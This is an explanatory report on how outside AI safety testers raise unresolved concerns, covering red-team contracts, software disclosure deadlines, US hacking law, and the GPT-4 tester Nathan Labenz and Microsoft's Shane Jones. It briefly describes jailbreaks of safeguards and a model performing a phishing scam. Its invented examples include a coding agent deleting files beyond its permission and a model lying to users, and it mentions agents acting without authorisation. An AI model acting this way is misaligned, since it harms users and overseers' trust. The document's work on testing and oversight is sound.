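# How external AI safety testers can raise unresolved concerns, and what they risk

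## Who tests AI models from outside, and what it means for a concern to go unaddressed

External AI safety testers do not work for the company that built the model they test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers invite specialists to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, mostly in the weeks before a release. Others test the public product without an invitation. Any of these testers may find a flaw, meaning behaviour that puts safety, security or people's rights at risk. The developer then decides whether to fix the model or release it as it stands. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published in autumn 2026, no law obliges developers to bring in outside evaluators, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it. If the developer does not address a warning, the tester has to work within a contract, voluntary promises and whistleblower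 laws written mostly for employees.

### Red teaming and third-party evaluation

Red teaming means trying to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the weaknesses this exposes. In third-party evaluation, an outside organisation tests the model under an agreement, usually with its own methods, and reports what it finds. The two overlap, and one organisation may do both. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a single test or measurement, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement that can also draw on documents and interviews.

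OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The company's white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2024) describes a campaign in four steps. Staff first choose the subject areas and the testers, then decide which versions of the model the testers will get. Next, they supply an interface, instructions and a format for writing up results. Last, they sort the results and turn some into automated tests that the company can run on later models.

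OpenAI chooses outside testers based on the risks its staff expect. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias. Internal teams set the first priorities because they have already seen early results, and the testers can then broaden or refine them.

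When testers get access to a model matters as much as their expertise. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do at its most permissive, but it behaves differently from the released product, and findings may be out of date within weeks. Once some or all of the safeguards are in place, testers can look for gaps in them before the public does. Testing after release gives the most accurate picture of the product, but users have already been exposed to any problems the testers find.

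A tester may see several of these stages. In Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, one person who worked on GPT-4o described testing five or six versions over three months. Evaluation organisations sometimes get more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that biology and cybersecurity evaluators tested models both with and without safeguards, and that experts tried a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces before its answer.

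Most outside evaluators still have "black-box" access, which means they can question the model and read its output but cannot inspect its internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability. They also found that evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but received four, NPR reported.

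A tester can know a model well without knowing much about the plans for it. According to the white paper, the instructions describe the model "to the extent appropriate". None of the paper's four steps has OpenAI tell testers the launch date, which results would delay the launch, or what happened to their findings. A request to test can itself suggest that a release is near, because evaluators often hear only 10 to 14 days before a public release, as Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR. When developers do share internal results, evaluators may have to take them on trust. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI attested to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Ahmad and colleagues concede part of the problem in their conclusion, writing that red teaming needs thresholds set from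 outside and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

### Five kinds of external contributor

Individual red teamers are specialists in fields such as medicine, law or nuclear weapons whom the developer recruits directly. OpenAI pays its red teamers, though some decline the money, and usually asks them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing specified confidential information. Sherwood News spoke to four of them in 2024, and two asked for anonymity because of that agreement. The developer can cut off a tester's access or leave them out of the next campaign. This can hurt them more than losing the fee, because early access to a model can help their own research or business. Ahmad and colleagues list this advantage as a fairness problem, and it also gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

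An employee of an evaluation organisation is bound by the agreement the organisation signs, typically an NDA that gives the developer a right to review publications. OpenAI offers every outside assessor payment, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it receives access to unreleased models and to computing it does not fully pay for. A developer displeased with one employee's report can withhold the next model from the whole organisation, so the tester's own managers may resist a concern before it reaches the developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

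Embedded assessors work for a period with access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations and can redact confidential information before they publish, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The developer controls which systems and staff an assessor can reach, and it can choose not to renew the arrangement because the programmes are voluntary.

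The developer neither invites nor pays independent testers. Usually they have agreed only to the terms of service for an account. The developer can close that account, and a tester who broke the terms to demonstrate a flaw may also fear a lawsuit. Some independent work needs no account. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for signs of AI agents acting without authorisation. They found two months of activity on a public wiki and linked it to OpenAI. TNW called the attribution circumstantial, since neither had inside access. A developer can't stop this kind of research by closing an account, but the researchers lack the records that would settle the question.

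Crowd and data workers have the most distant relationship with the developer. A contractor hires them, often in large numbers, to write hostile prompts or grade a model's answers. The contractor normally also pays them, sets their confidentiality terms and assigns their tasks. The developer can end the contract or ask for a worker's removal without ever dealing with the worker. The tools workers use may also limit what they can say. Ahmad and colleagues contrast an open chat window, which encourages exploration, with data-labelling screens that steer testers into specific tasks. They also warn that exposure to harmful material can harm red teamers psychologically, and recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support.

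### When a concern counts as unaddressed

Many findings do lead to changes. Red teamers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built safeguards and tests against it. Most of the four testers who spoke to Sherwood News said the company listened and made changes, although they are a small and friendly sample because OpenAI had recruited them. A concern can still stall at several points between being reported and being fixed. The five situations below cover most of these points, each with an invented example.

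- The developer does not reply. A chemist reports that an unreleased model gives dangerous laboratory advice it ought to refuse. She sends two reminders in three weeks and hears nothing. Her report may be lost, or an engineer may be working on it; she has no way to tell. One GPT-4 tester described the OpenAI staff who ran the process as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work".

- The developer disputes the finding. A psychologist reports that a chatbot encourages a user's extreme dieting. The developer answers that the reply is within its content policy. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and developers can differ over what counts as safe behaviour. After a campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers an example and, if none does, whether to write one.

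- The developer accepts the finding and ships the model unfixed. A programmer shows that a coding agent deletes files outside the folder it has permission to use. The contact person thanks him and logs the fault, and the agent goes on sale the following Tuesday with the same behaviour. The developer may have judged the risk tolerable, but he has not seen the reasoning.

- The developer says it has fixed the flaw, and the tester cannot check. An evaluator learns that a new filter now blocks the attack she reported. Her access ended the week before, and the version she tested had no such filter. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change so much before release that evaluators have in effect tested a different one.

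- The published safety report misstates the finding or leaves it out. An organisation catches a model lying to its user in 30 of 200 trials. The report says that outside testers "observed occasional inaccuracies".

Outsiders find it hard to judge omissions from a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, because developers have wide discretion over what goes into it. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of questionnaires on developers' safety practices, that it reports testers' findings "where possible and relevant". It followed a better practice when outside experts reviewed its risk experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download. OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so an expert who disagreed could respond to its reasons.

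### Whom a tester can tell

The closest person a tester can raise a concern with is their contact at the developer, who knows the project and can often get a fault fixed without a formal complaint. Senior management and the board come next. They can change a launch date, which the contact usually cannot, but the tester may not have been introduced to them.

Outside the company, a tester can first take a concern to other testers, who can confirm that the flaw is real or explain why it is not. Evaluators know one another through an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, but an NDA may forbid them to share findings. A tester can also report the concern to a coordinating body, which passes the report to the companies concerned and tracks the response. Software security has relied on such bodies for decades.

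Regulators and legislators are further removed, but they have powers that testers lack, such as demanding documents. They have begun to use their powers on AI developers. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide inquiry in 2026, and in November ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control". The press and the public are the most distant audience. Once a tester gives them information, neither the tester nor the developer can take it back.

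### How outsiders differ from employees

An employee can read internal messages, question the engineers and sit in the meeting where managers decide to launch a model. Outsiders see much less, even if they work in the company's offices. Von Arx told NPR, in a report that WXPR republished, that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors has access to the company's internal Slack, its staff messaging system. An outsider can therefore often prove what a model did on a given day, but can seldom prove what the developer knew about it or chose to do. This weakens an accusation of negligence far more than a report of a flaw, and it leaves outsiders open to the reply that they lack context.

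Outsiders generally have less pay at stake than employees. A red teamer risks a fee, while an employee may risk a salary and shares in the company. But outsiders can also lose access to new models, without which an evaluation organisation has little to evaluate. The field is also small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. A tester who falls out with one developer may therefore find that future employers and collaborators have heard about it.

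The law also tends to protect employees more than external testers. Statutes often forbid companies from dismissing employees for reporting a danger. If a developer stops inviting a red teamer, employment law usually doesn't recognise that as a loss, and the red teamer may still owe the developer confidentiality under an NDA.

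## Before 2022: The disclosure rules that software security had already worked out

Before AI developers invited outsiders to test their models, software researchers had to decide what to do when a company left a flaw unrepaired. Users cannot protect themselves against a flaw they have never heard of, but publishing it also informs criminals, who may exploit it before a repair exists. Over about three decades, most researchers settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately, gives it a set time to repair the flaw, and then publishes.

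### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

At first, people who found software flaws mostly reported them in private and waited. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the early internet. The US government then funded a coordinating body at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Its staff passed reports to the companies and generally kept quiet until a fix was ready. Companies therefore faced little pressure to fix flaws quickly, and anyone else who found the same flaw could keep exploiting it in the meantime.

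Frustrated researchers could also turn to Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, where subscribers posted the full details of flaws, sometimes with working attack code and often without warning the company. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that users had a right to defend themselves and that companies acted only when someone embarrassed them. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" in a 2001 essay and blamed published attack code for helping the people who wrote that year's worms.

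Coordinated disclosure borrows from both practices. The finder tells the company first and gives it time to fix the flaw, but keeps the right to publish. Many people called this "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft switched to "coordinated" in 2010, partly because the older name implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a 2016 report by a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gives a fuller definition. Under this definition, the finder waits to publish until there is a fix or another protection, provided that the company stays responsive and nobody is already exploiting the flaw. A finder who publishes sooner should still work with the company on telling users how to protect themselves.

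Two voluntary international standards describe how companies should handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company receives reports from outsiders and publishes warnings to users. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's internal work, from confirming a reported flaw to developing, testing and releasing the fix. Neither standard sets a date after which a finder may publish. Coordinators and researchers set those deadlines themselves.

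### Deadlines of 45 and 90 days

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. If publication had to wait for a patch, a vendor could postpone it indefinitely by doing nothing. CERT/CC said it aimed to balance the public's need to know against "the vendors' need for time to respond effectively", according to Government Technology. It would still withhold exploits (code that shows how to attack a flaw). Route Fifty (2000) called the policy "fuller, though not total" disclosure.

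CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows publication earlier or later than the usual 45 days if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair requires a change to an established technical standard. CERT/CC tells the affected companies when it plans to publish and negotiates another date if necessary. It also credits the finder unless the finder objects.

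Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' software since 2014, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Until 2020, its researchers could publish once the company had fixed the flaw. The team then began a trial of waiting the full 90 days by default, even after an early fix, as ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported. It wanted companies to repair flaws more thoroughly and more users to install the patches.

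In April 2021 Project Zero switched to a "90+30" model. *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* (Paganini, 2021) described the model as giving users time to install a patch before attackers could read the technical details. According to the policy page of Google Project Zero (2019), which the team has since updated, the details appear 30 days after the fix if the company releases one within 90 days, and at the 90-day deadline otherwise. For a flaw repaired on day 40, Project Zero could have published the details that day under its original practice, would normally have waited until day 90 in 2020, and would publish on day 70 under the 2021 rule.

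In July 2025, the team began another trial. It now publishes the names of the company and the product, the date of the report, and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The 90-day and 30-day periods still apply to the technical details, so outsiders can see that a company has an open report long before they learn how to attack the product.

### Whether publication speeds up repairs

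Deadlines make sense only if publication, or the prospect of it, gets companies to act. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) ran the best-known test of this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and measured how long software companies took to release a patch. They estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment.

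That figure describes a rate, so it does not mean that two and a half times as many flaws are eventually repaired. Suppose a company that has not yet patched a flaw has a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day. Half of all such flaws would have a patch after about five weeks. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 4.7%, half would have one after about two weeks. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase at 137% and estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

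The 2006 version also showed that companies responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with the companies, or that the companies valued its analysis. A finder may therefore benefit from going through a coordinator, apart from the threat of publication.

The study's main weakness is that finders chose whether to keep a flaw secret or publish it, and they may have chosen differently for dangerous flaws. The problem is visible in Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), which re-analysed data from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had shared. In the raw figures, companies took longer to patch public flaws. The blogger's explanation was that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that companies repaired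 those first.

After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that private reporting made patches 35% slower, or 63% slower in a revised model. But the published output does not clearly support this. The model estimates the chance of a patch over time, so a positive value for private reporting would ordinarily mean faster patches, and the average value is positive. The blogger also called the averaging "hand waving" and the first model's quality "very poor". The post shows how much such estimates depend on which flaws finders publish, but it does not independently confirm the 2010 result.

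The effects of disclosure also depend on what the finder publishes. The security company Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone released attack code before a patch existed, criminals gained a head start and companies showed no added urgency, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This supports CERT/CC's practice of describing a flaw while withholding the attack code. It doesn't conflict with the findings of Arora and colleagues, who measured how quickly software makers released patches after a flaw became public. Both sets of results concern conventional software, and the patch-speed data are more than twenty years old.

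### Two attempts to silence researchers

A deadline protects a finder only if the company accepts that the finder may publish. In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at the security firm Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to speak at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. He had worked out how an attacker could take control of Cisco routers, which direct internet traffic. Cisco had released a fix that spring, but many customers had not installed it and did not know how serious the problem was.

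ISS at first supported the talk but withdrew its support under pressure from Cisco. Cisco had workers cut Lynn's pages out of the printed conference book. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway on 27 July. The same day, the two companies asked a federal court in California for an order against Lynn and the conference organisers. They alleged that Lynn had infringed copyright, revealed trade secrets and broken his confidentiality obligations.

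The parties settled the next day, so no judge decided whether the talk had been lawful. Lynn accepted a permanent court injunction that required him to give up his materials and stop discussing the research. His slides had spread online, however, so the lawsuit did not keep the research secret. The FBI made inquiries, but prosecutors never charged him, and Cisco's competitor Juniper Networks later hired him. Lynn's position resembled that of an employee of an AI evaluation organisation today, because his own employer had a business relationship to protect and joined the case against him.

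For a class project, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, studied the fare cards of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, the public agency that runs Boston's subway. They planned to present their work at the DEF CON conference on Sunday 10 August 2008, leaving out details someone would need to ride free. They met the authority's representatives that week. On Friday 8 August, the authority sued them and MIT, claiming among other things that the talk would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

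On the Saturday, a federal judge temporarily ordered the students not to give out information that would help anyone attack the fare system, and they cancelled the talk. The order achieved little else, because the organisers had already given the slides to conference attendees. The authority had also attached the students' confidential report to its public court papers.

Ten days later, after the conference had ended, another judge refused to extend the restriction. He thought that the Act probably covered sending harmful code to a computer, but that it did not cover speaking to an audience. The two sides later settled, and the students agreed to help the authority improve its system. If a court acts on a weak claim before hearing the full case, that claim can do as much damage as a strong one to a researcher with a date to meet.

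### What researchers said about legal threats in 2016

Lynn and the MIT students are famous because their cases reached court. To find out how ordinary researchers behaved, the NTIA working group ran an online survey. It received responses from 414 researchers in 51 countries, and about half of the researchers were in the United States. A separate survey of software companies and operators received 285 responses. The group recruited through social media, the press and personal contacts, and warned that the sample would lean towards people who already knew about disclosure.

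Sixty percent of the researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Even so, 92% generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Of the rest, half typically went straight to the public and half kept their findings to themselves. NTIA concluded that fear of legal action was not an absolute barrier but might push researchers away from their usual choice.

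Silence from the company caused more trouble. Of those who answered, 95% expected to be told when the company had resolved the problem, but only 58% had been told. More than a quarter had published a flaw because the company missed a timeline, and another 20% had considered it. But among researchers who expected a timeline, only 18% thought companies should keep to it whatever the circumstances of the flaw. The working group inferred that researchers cared more about understanding the company's decisions than about holding it to one date.

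These figures reflect the attitudes of people willing to answer a survey on disclosure and don't measure how often companies sue. They also exclude anyone who had already quit the field out of fear. Still, they suggest that a company can prevent many unplanned publications by replying.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its limits

Much of the legal fear in the United States comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information. The Act applies to essentially any computer connected to the internet. According to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Cybercrime*, victims can also sue under the Act, and maximum prison terms range from one year for simple trespass to life when intentional damage results in a death.

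For years, courts disagreed about whether people committed a federal crime if they had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. If the law was read broadly, breaking a website's terms of service might be a crime. This mattered to security researchers because those terms often forbid the testing that exposes flaws.

The Supreme Court took the narrower reading in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information from the database. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains the distinction with two folders. A person who is allowed to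 open folder Y does not violate this part of the Act by opening it for a bad reason, but could violate it by getting into folder X, which is closed to them.

Justice Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, argued that a person who may enter a property for one purpose can still trespass by entering it for another, and he saw no reason to treat a database differently. The majority's reading keeps website owners from in effect writing criminal law through their terms of service.

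In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can close off part of a computer, or whether a contract can too. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the majority cited, said in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that the ruling "doesn't answer everything" but "answers a lot". Breaking a contract that restricts the purpose of access now looks like a poor basis for a prosecution, though breaking one that bars someone from a particular file altogether might still be enough.

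In May 2022 the Justice Department for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. Section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for federal prosecutors sets three conditions. The person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. The department stressed in its announcement that searching for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

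Prosecutors also may not bring a case that rests only on a breach of a public website's terms of service. But once someone has received and understood an unambiguous written demand to stop, the department treats any later access as unauthorised. Under this policy, a tester who breaks a chatbot's terms by asking prohibited questions from his own account is unlikely to face federal charges for that breach. If the developer then withdraws his permission in writing and he opens a second account under another name, he loses much of this protection, though prosecutors would still have to weigh whether he was acting in good faith.

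The policy guides federal prosecutors but gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, so they cannot treat it as a firm assurance against liability, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warned. It does not bind state prosecutors, and the department can rewrite it. Companies can still sue under the Act's civil provision, or outside the Act for breach of contract, copyright infringement or theft of trade secrets. Cisco and ISS relied on claims outside the Act against Lynn in 2005, and the 2022 policy would not have helped him.

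### Three assumptions that fit AI badly

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the company can reproduce the flaw. An engineer at Cisco could run Lynn's attack on the same software and expect the same result. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question may produce a dangerous answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. If the dangerous answer appears in 2% of attempts, a developer who tries 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. A useful report therefore has to give the number of trials, the settings and the exact version of the model.

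The deadlines also depend on a patch that closes the hole. In the NTIA survey, 57% of researchers expected to be able to test whatever protection the company released. An AI developer may retrain the model or add a filter, but either can block the reported prompt while a paraphrase still works. It is then hard to say when the flaw was fixed, so a rule such as Project Zero's 30 days after a fix has no clear starting point. The deadlines are also too long for testing before release. Evaluators often get two weeks' notice or less, so a 45-day deadline would expire about a month after the public began using the model.

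Finally, the usual rules suit a finder who has signed nothing. The MIT students owed the transit authority no confidentiality, and a finder who buys a product in a shop can normally choose a publication date without anyone's consent. Most AI testers, however, are bound by an NDA or at least by an account's terms of service. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of an NDA before reporting a flaw to CERT/CC. A tester who waits the full 45 days and withholds every dangerous detail could still break the contract by publishing the rest.

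## 2022 to 2024: Three cases of testers who went past their contact at the company

AI testers who were unhappy with a developer's answer in 2022 had no equivalent of CERT/CC's 45-day rule, so they had to decide for themselves whom to approach next and how long to wait. Three of the disputes that followed became public in some detail. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, took his doubts about GPT-4 to a member of OpenAI's board in autumn 2022. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to US officials about an image generator that ran on an OpenAI model. In November 2024, a group of artists gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator.

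### What Labenz found in GPT-4

Labenz got access to GPT-4 as a paying OpenAI customer. His company, Waymark, makes software that generates video advertisements. In early 2022 it joined an OpenAI programme that cost a couple of thousand dollars a month and came with an account manager. Waymark's staff gave so much useful feedback that OpenAI included the company in an early preview, Labenz recalled in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast he co-hosts. In late August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI emailed him access to a new model under a code name.

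He had recently handed over the job of chief executive, so he could drop his other work. An OpenAI employee interviewed him as a customer and asked whether the model might be useful in office work. He answered that he already preferred it to seeing a doctor. After the interview, he thought the staff underestimated what they had built. He asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI invited him to its red team's Slack channel.

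Labenz tested the model without pay for about two months, for 80 hours a week by his own estimate. He had heard that other testers received $100 an hour, but OpenAI never mentioned a fee and he never asked. In his written account from November 2023, The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he put the red team at about 30 people, half of them active, and complained that OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reported 50 academics and experts over six months, so he may have seen only part of the effort.

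The first version Labenz tested would do almost anything he asked. OpenAI had trained it to earn high ratings from people who judged its answers, and the surest way to do that is to give people what they ask for. The model therefore learned to fulfil violent and criminal requests as readily as harmless ones. When Labenz posed as an extremist who wanted to slow AI progress, it proposed assassinations and named targets. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later supported this part of his account with examples of the early version's behaviour.

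Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version labelled "-safety" and told the testers to expect it to refuse every unsafe category of request. It refused a dangerous question asked bluntly, but Labenz got an answer anyway within minutes and, in his view, without any special skill. When he reported this, the staff asked whether he was using the right version and said they could not reproduce the result. He told them he had many screenshots.

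Labenz was more worried about OpenAI's pace than about the failed safeguard. He feared that the company was making its models more powerful faster than it was learning to control them, so the next one might be too dangerous to release. He thought GPT-4 itself was too weak to cause a catastrophe, and he told OpenAI that he supported its launch. He asked whether the company had set any conditions for releasing GPT-4, and what it would do if it still could not control later models. The staff were friendly and assured him that they had a plan, but they would not tell him anything about it.

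A developer can repair a faulty safeguard and let the tester try again. But Labenz could not find out through testing whether OpenAI had a sound plan for its next model; someone at the company had to be willing to tell him.

### The call to the board and his removal

Labenz told his contacts that they had put him in "an uncomfortable position" and that he felt obliged to tell someone more senior. As he remembers it, they didn't forbid this or suggest whom to approach. He then described the model to a few friends in AI safety research, hoping one of them would know about OpenAI's plans. None had heard a credible summary of what the model could do. They advised him to keep the matter within the company and speak to a member of the nonprofit board that governed it. They believed several board members had joined because they cared about safety.

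One of the friends arranged a conversation with the board member, who had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, but had not used it. Labenz, a customer, had by then used it for two months. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he recalled the board member saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." Labenz urged the board member to try the model and to find out whether control was keeping up with capability. The board member thanked him and promised to look into it.

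Meanwhile another red teamer, whom Labenz had consulted, told OpenAI about their conversation. Labenz thinks this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up competition between developers. The staff who ran the red team called Labenz to a video meeting, told him that talking to people outside OpenAI was inappropriate, and removed him from the programme. The board member then wrote that the team had described Labenz as "guilty of indiscretions" and that the board member would handle the matter internally from then on. Labenz never learned the outcome.

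OpenAI's stated reason was therefore that he had talked to outsiders, not that he had approached the board. The company had grounds for objecting, since it was keeping GPT-4 secret and he had described its abilities to several people who did not work there. He also admits that he "skirted" an instruction not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, by typing the questions in by hand. In his defense, he had warned his contacts, had published nothing, and could not have reached the board without his friends. Whoever was right, OpenAI's staff could now answer the board member's questions by pointing to his conduct instead of his findings.

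Labenz has told the story at length but hasn't said what, if anything, he signed. Another early tester, Rachel Freedman, did sign an NDA. In *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*, she recalls a programme that gave perhaps five to ten researchers access to GPT-4 before its release. They had to keep even the programme's existence confidential, though OpenAI has since lifted that requirement. Her group may have been separate from his. If Labenz signed a similar agreement, he probably broke it when he consulted his friends, but he doesn't describe OpenAI citing a contract or threatening to sue him.

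All of this, including OpenAI's side, comes from Labenz's memory. He keeps everyone anonymous, which spares them embarrassment but makes the story hard to check. He has also warned that his memory of the board member's words may be "sort of a corrupted image" after so many retellings.

### Why Labenz waited a year

After his removal, Labenz considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress. He decided to wait, partly because he could still speak later but could not take a story back. The board member had assured him that efforts to keep the work safe were continuing. He was also worn out and had neglected the rest of his life for two months.

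OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few weeks later, which gave him a reason to keep waiting. The company had used GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one he had tested, and he took this as a sign that it wanted to test its safeguards where less could go wrong. On the first day he ran his old red-team prompts. The public soon found many ways around the safeguards, but these took some ingenuity, and the safeguards were far better than anything he had seen in the "-safety" version. He wrote to the team to say so. In a later message he urged OpenAI to tell future red teamers more about its plans, because showing people alarming behaviour without explanation might radicalise some of them. The staff replied that they had learned from the first programme and would do some things differently.

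Labenz's opinion of the company kept improving during 2023. OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for about six months before releasing it in March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke openly about the possibility of catastrophe, and in July the company promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling more capable systems. It and other developers also made commitments to the White House, including independent testing before release, which Labenz had called for in his red-team report. He concluded that he had seen a narrow slice of the work at a very early stage. Most of these steps were promises whose results nobody could yet judge, and he left open whether the effort would be adequate.

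He had a less comfortable reason for keeping quiet about one flaw. During the original testing, he had reported that GPT-4 would play a fraudster who manipulates someone into revealing personal information, a scam known as spear phishing when it is tailored to one victim. He repeated the request on each new version and reported the result. OpenAI thanked him each time, but the model kept complying. In November 2023, a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, refused his original request but still performed the scam when he asked more subtly.

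If CERT/CC's usual deadline had applied to a report from October 2022, it would have expired by mid-December. Labenz stayed silent for about 13 months, because he did not want to advertise a crime and because he worried about his relationship with OpenAI. He had tested without pay, but the company featured Waymark on its website, and he had already experienced what he called "a little bit of tit for tat".

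On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Labenz recorded The Cognitive Revolution's *[New] Context on the OpenAI Board’s Initial Decision to Fire Sam Altman* four days later. He had worried that his story would look like an attack on the company however carefully he told it, but he thought it could now be useful because people were looking for an explanation for the dismissal.

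Labenz did not claim to have caused Altman's dismissal, and suggested that his warning had at most "planted a seed". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, cautioned that practically everyone involved denied that a specific disagreement about safety was behind it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go. One board member had not tried the company's most important product, which is consistent with poor communication but doesn't show that Labenz's warning influenced the vote.

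### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Jones had a concern about a product made by his employer, Microsoft, but he was an outsider to OpenAI, which built the underlying model, DALL-E 3. Windows Central described him as a principal software engineering manager with six years at Microsoft. According to WHDH, he told Microsoft's board that he worked on red teaming and had spent months testing both DALL-E 3 and Copilot Designer, the Microsoft image generator that used it.

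His most serious finding was that Copilot Designer added harmful content to pictures when users hadn't asked for it. The prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman beside the wreck. Anyone using the tool, including children, could come across such pictures by accident. He also got the tool to draw teenagers with assault rifles, and he claimed to have found a vulnerability that let him bypass DALL-E 3's safeguards, as Quartz reported.

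Jones warned Microsoft in December 2023. The company told him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. When that produced no result, he published a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns (ABC 17 News, *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*). A manager then told him that Microsoft's lawyers had "demanded that I delete the post, which I reluctantly did", Jones wrote in his letter to the board, quoted by Fortune (2024).

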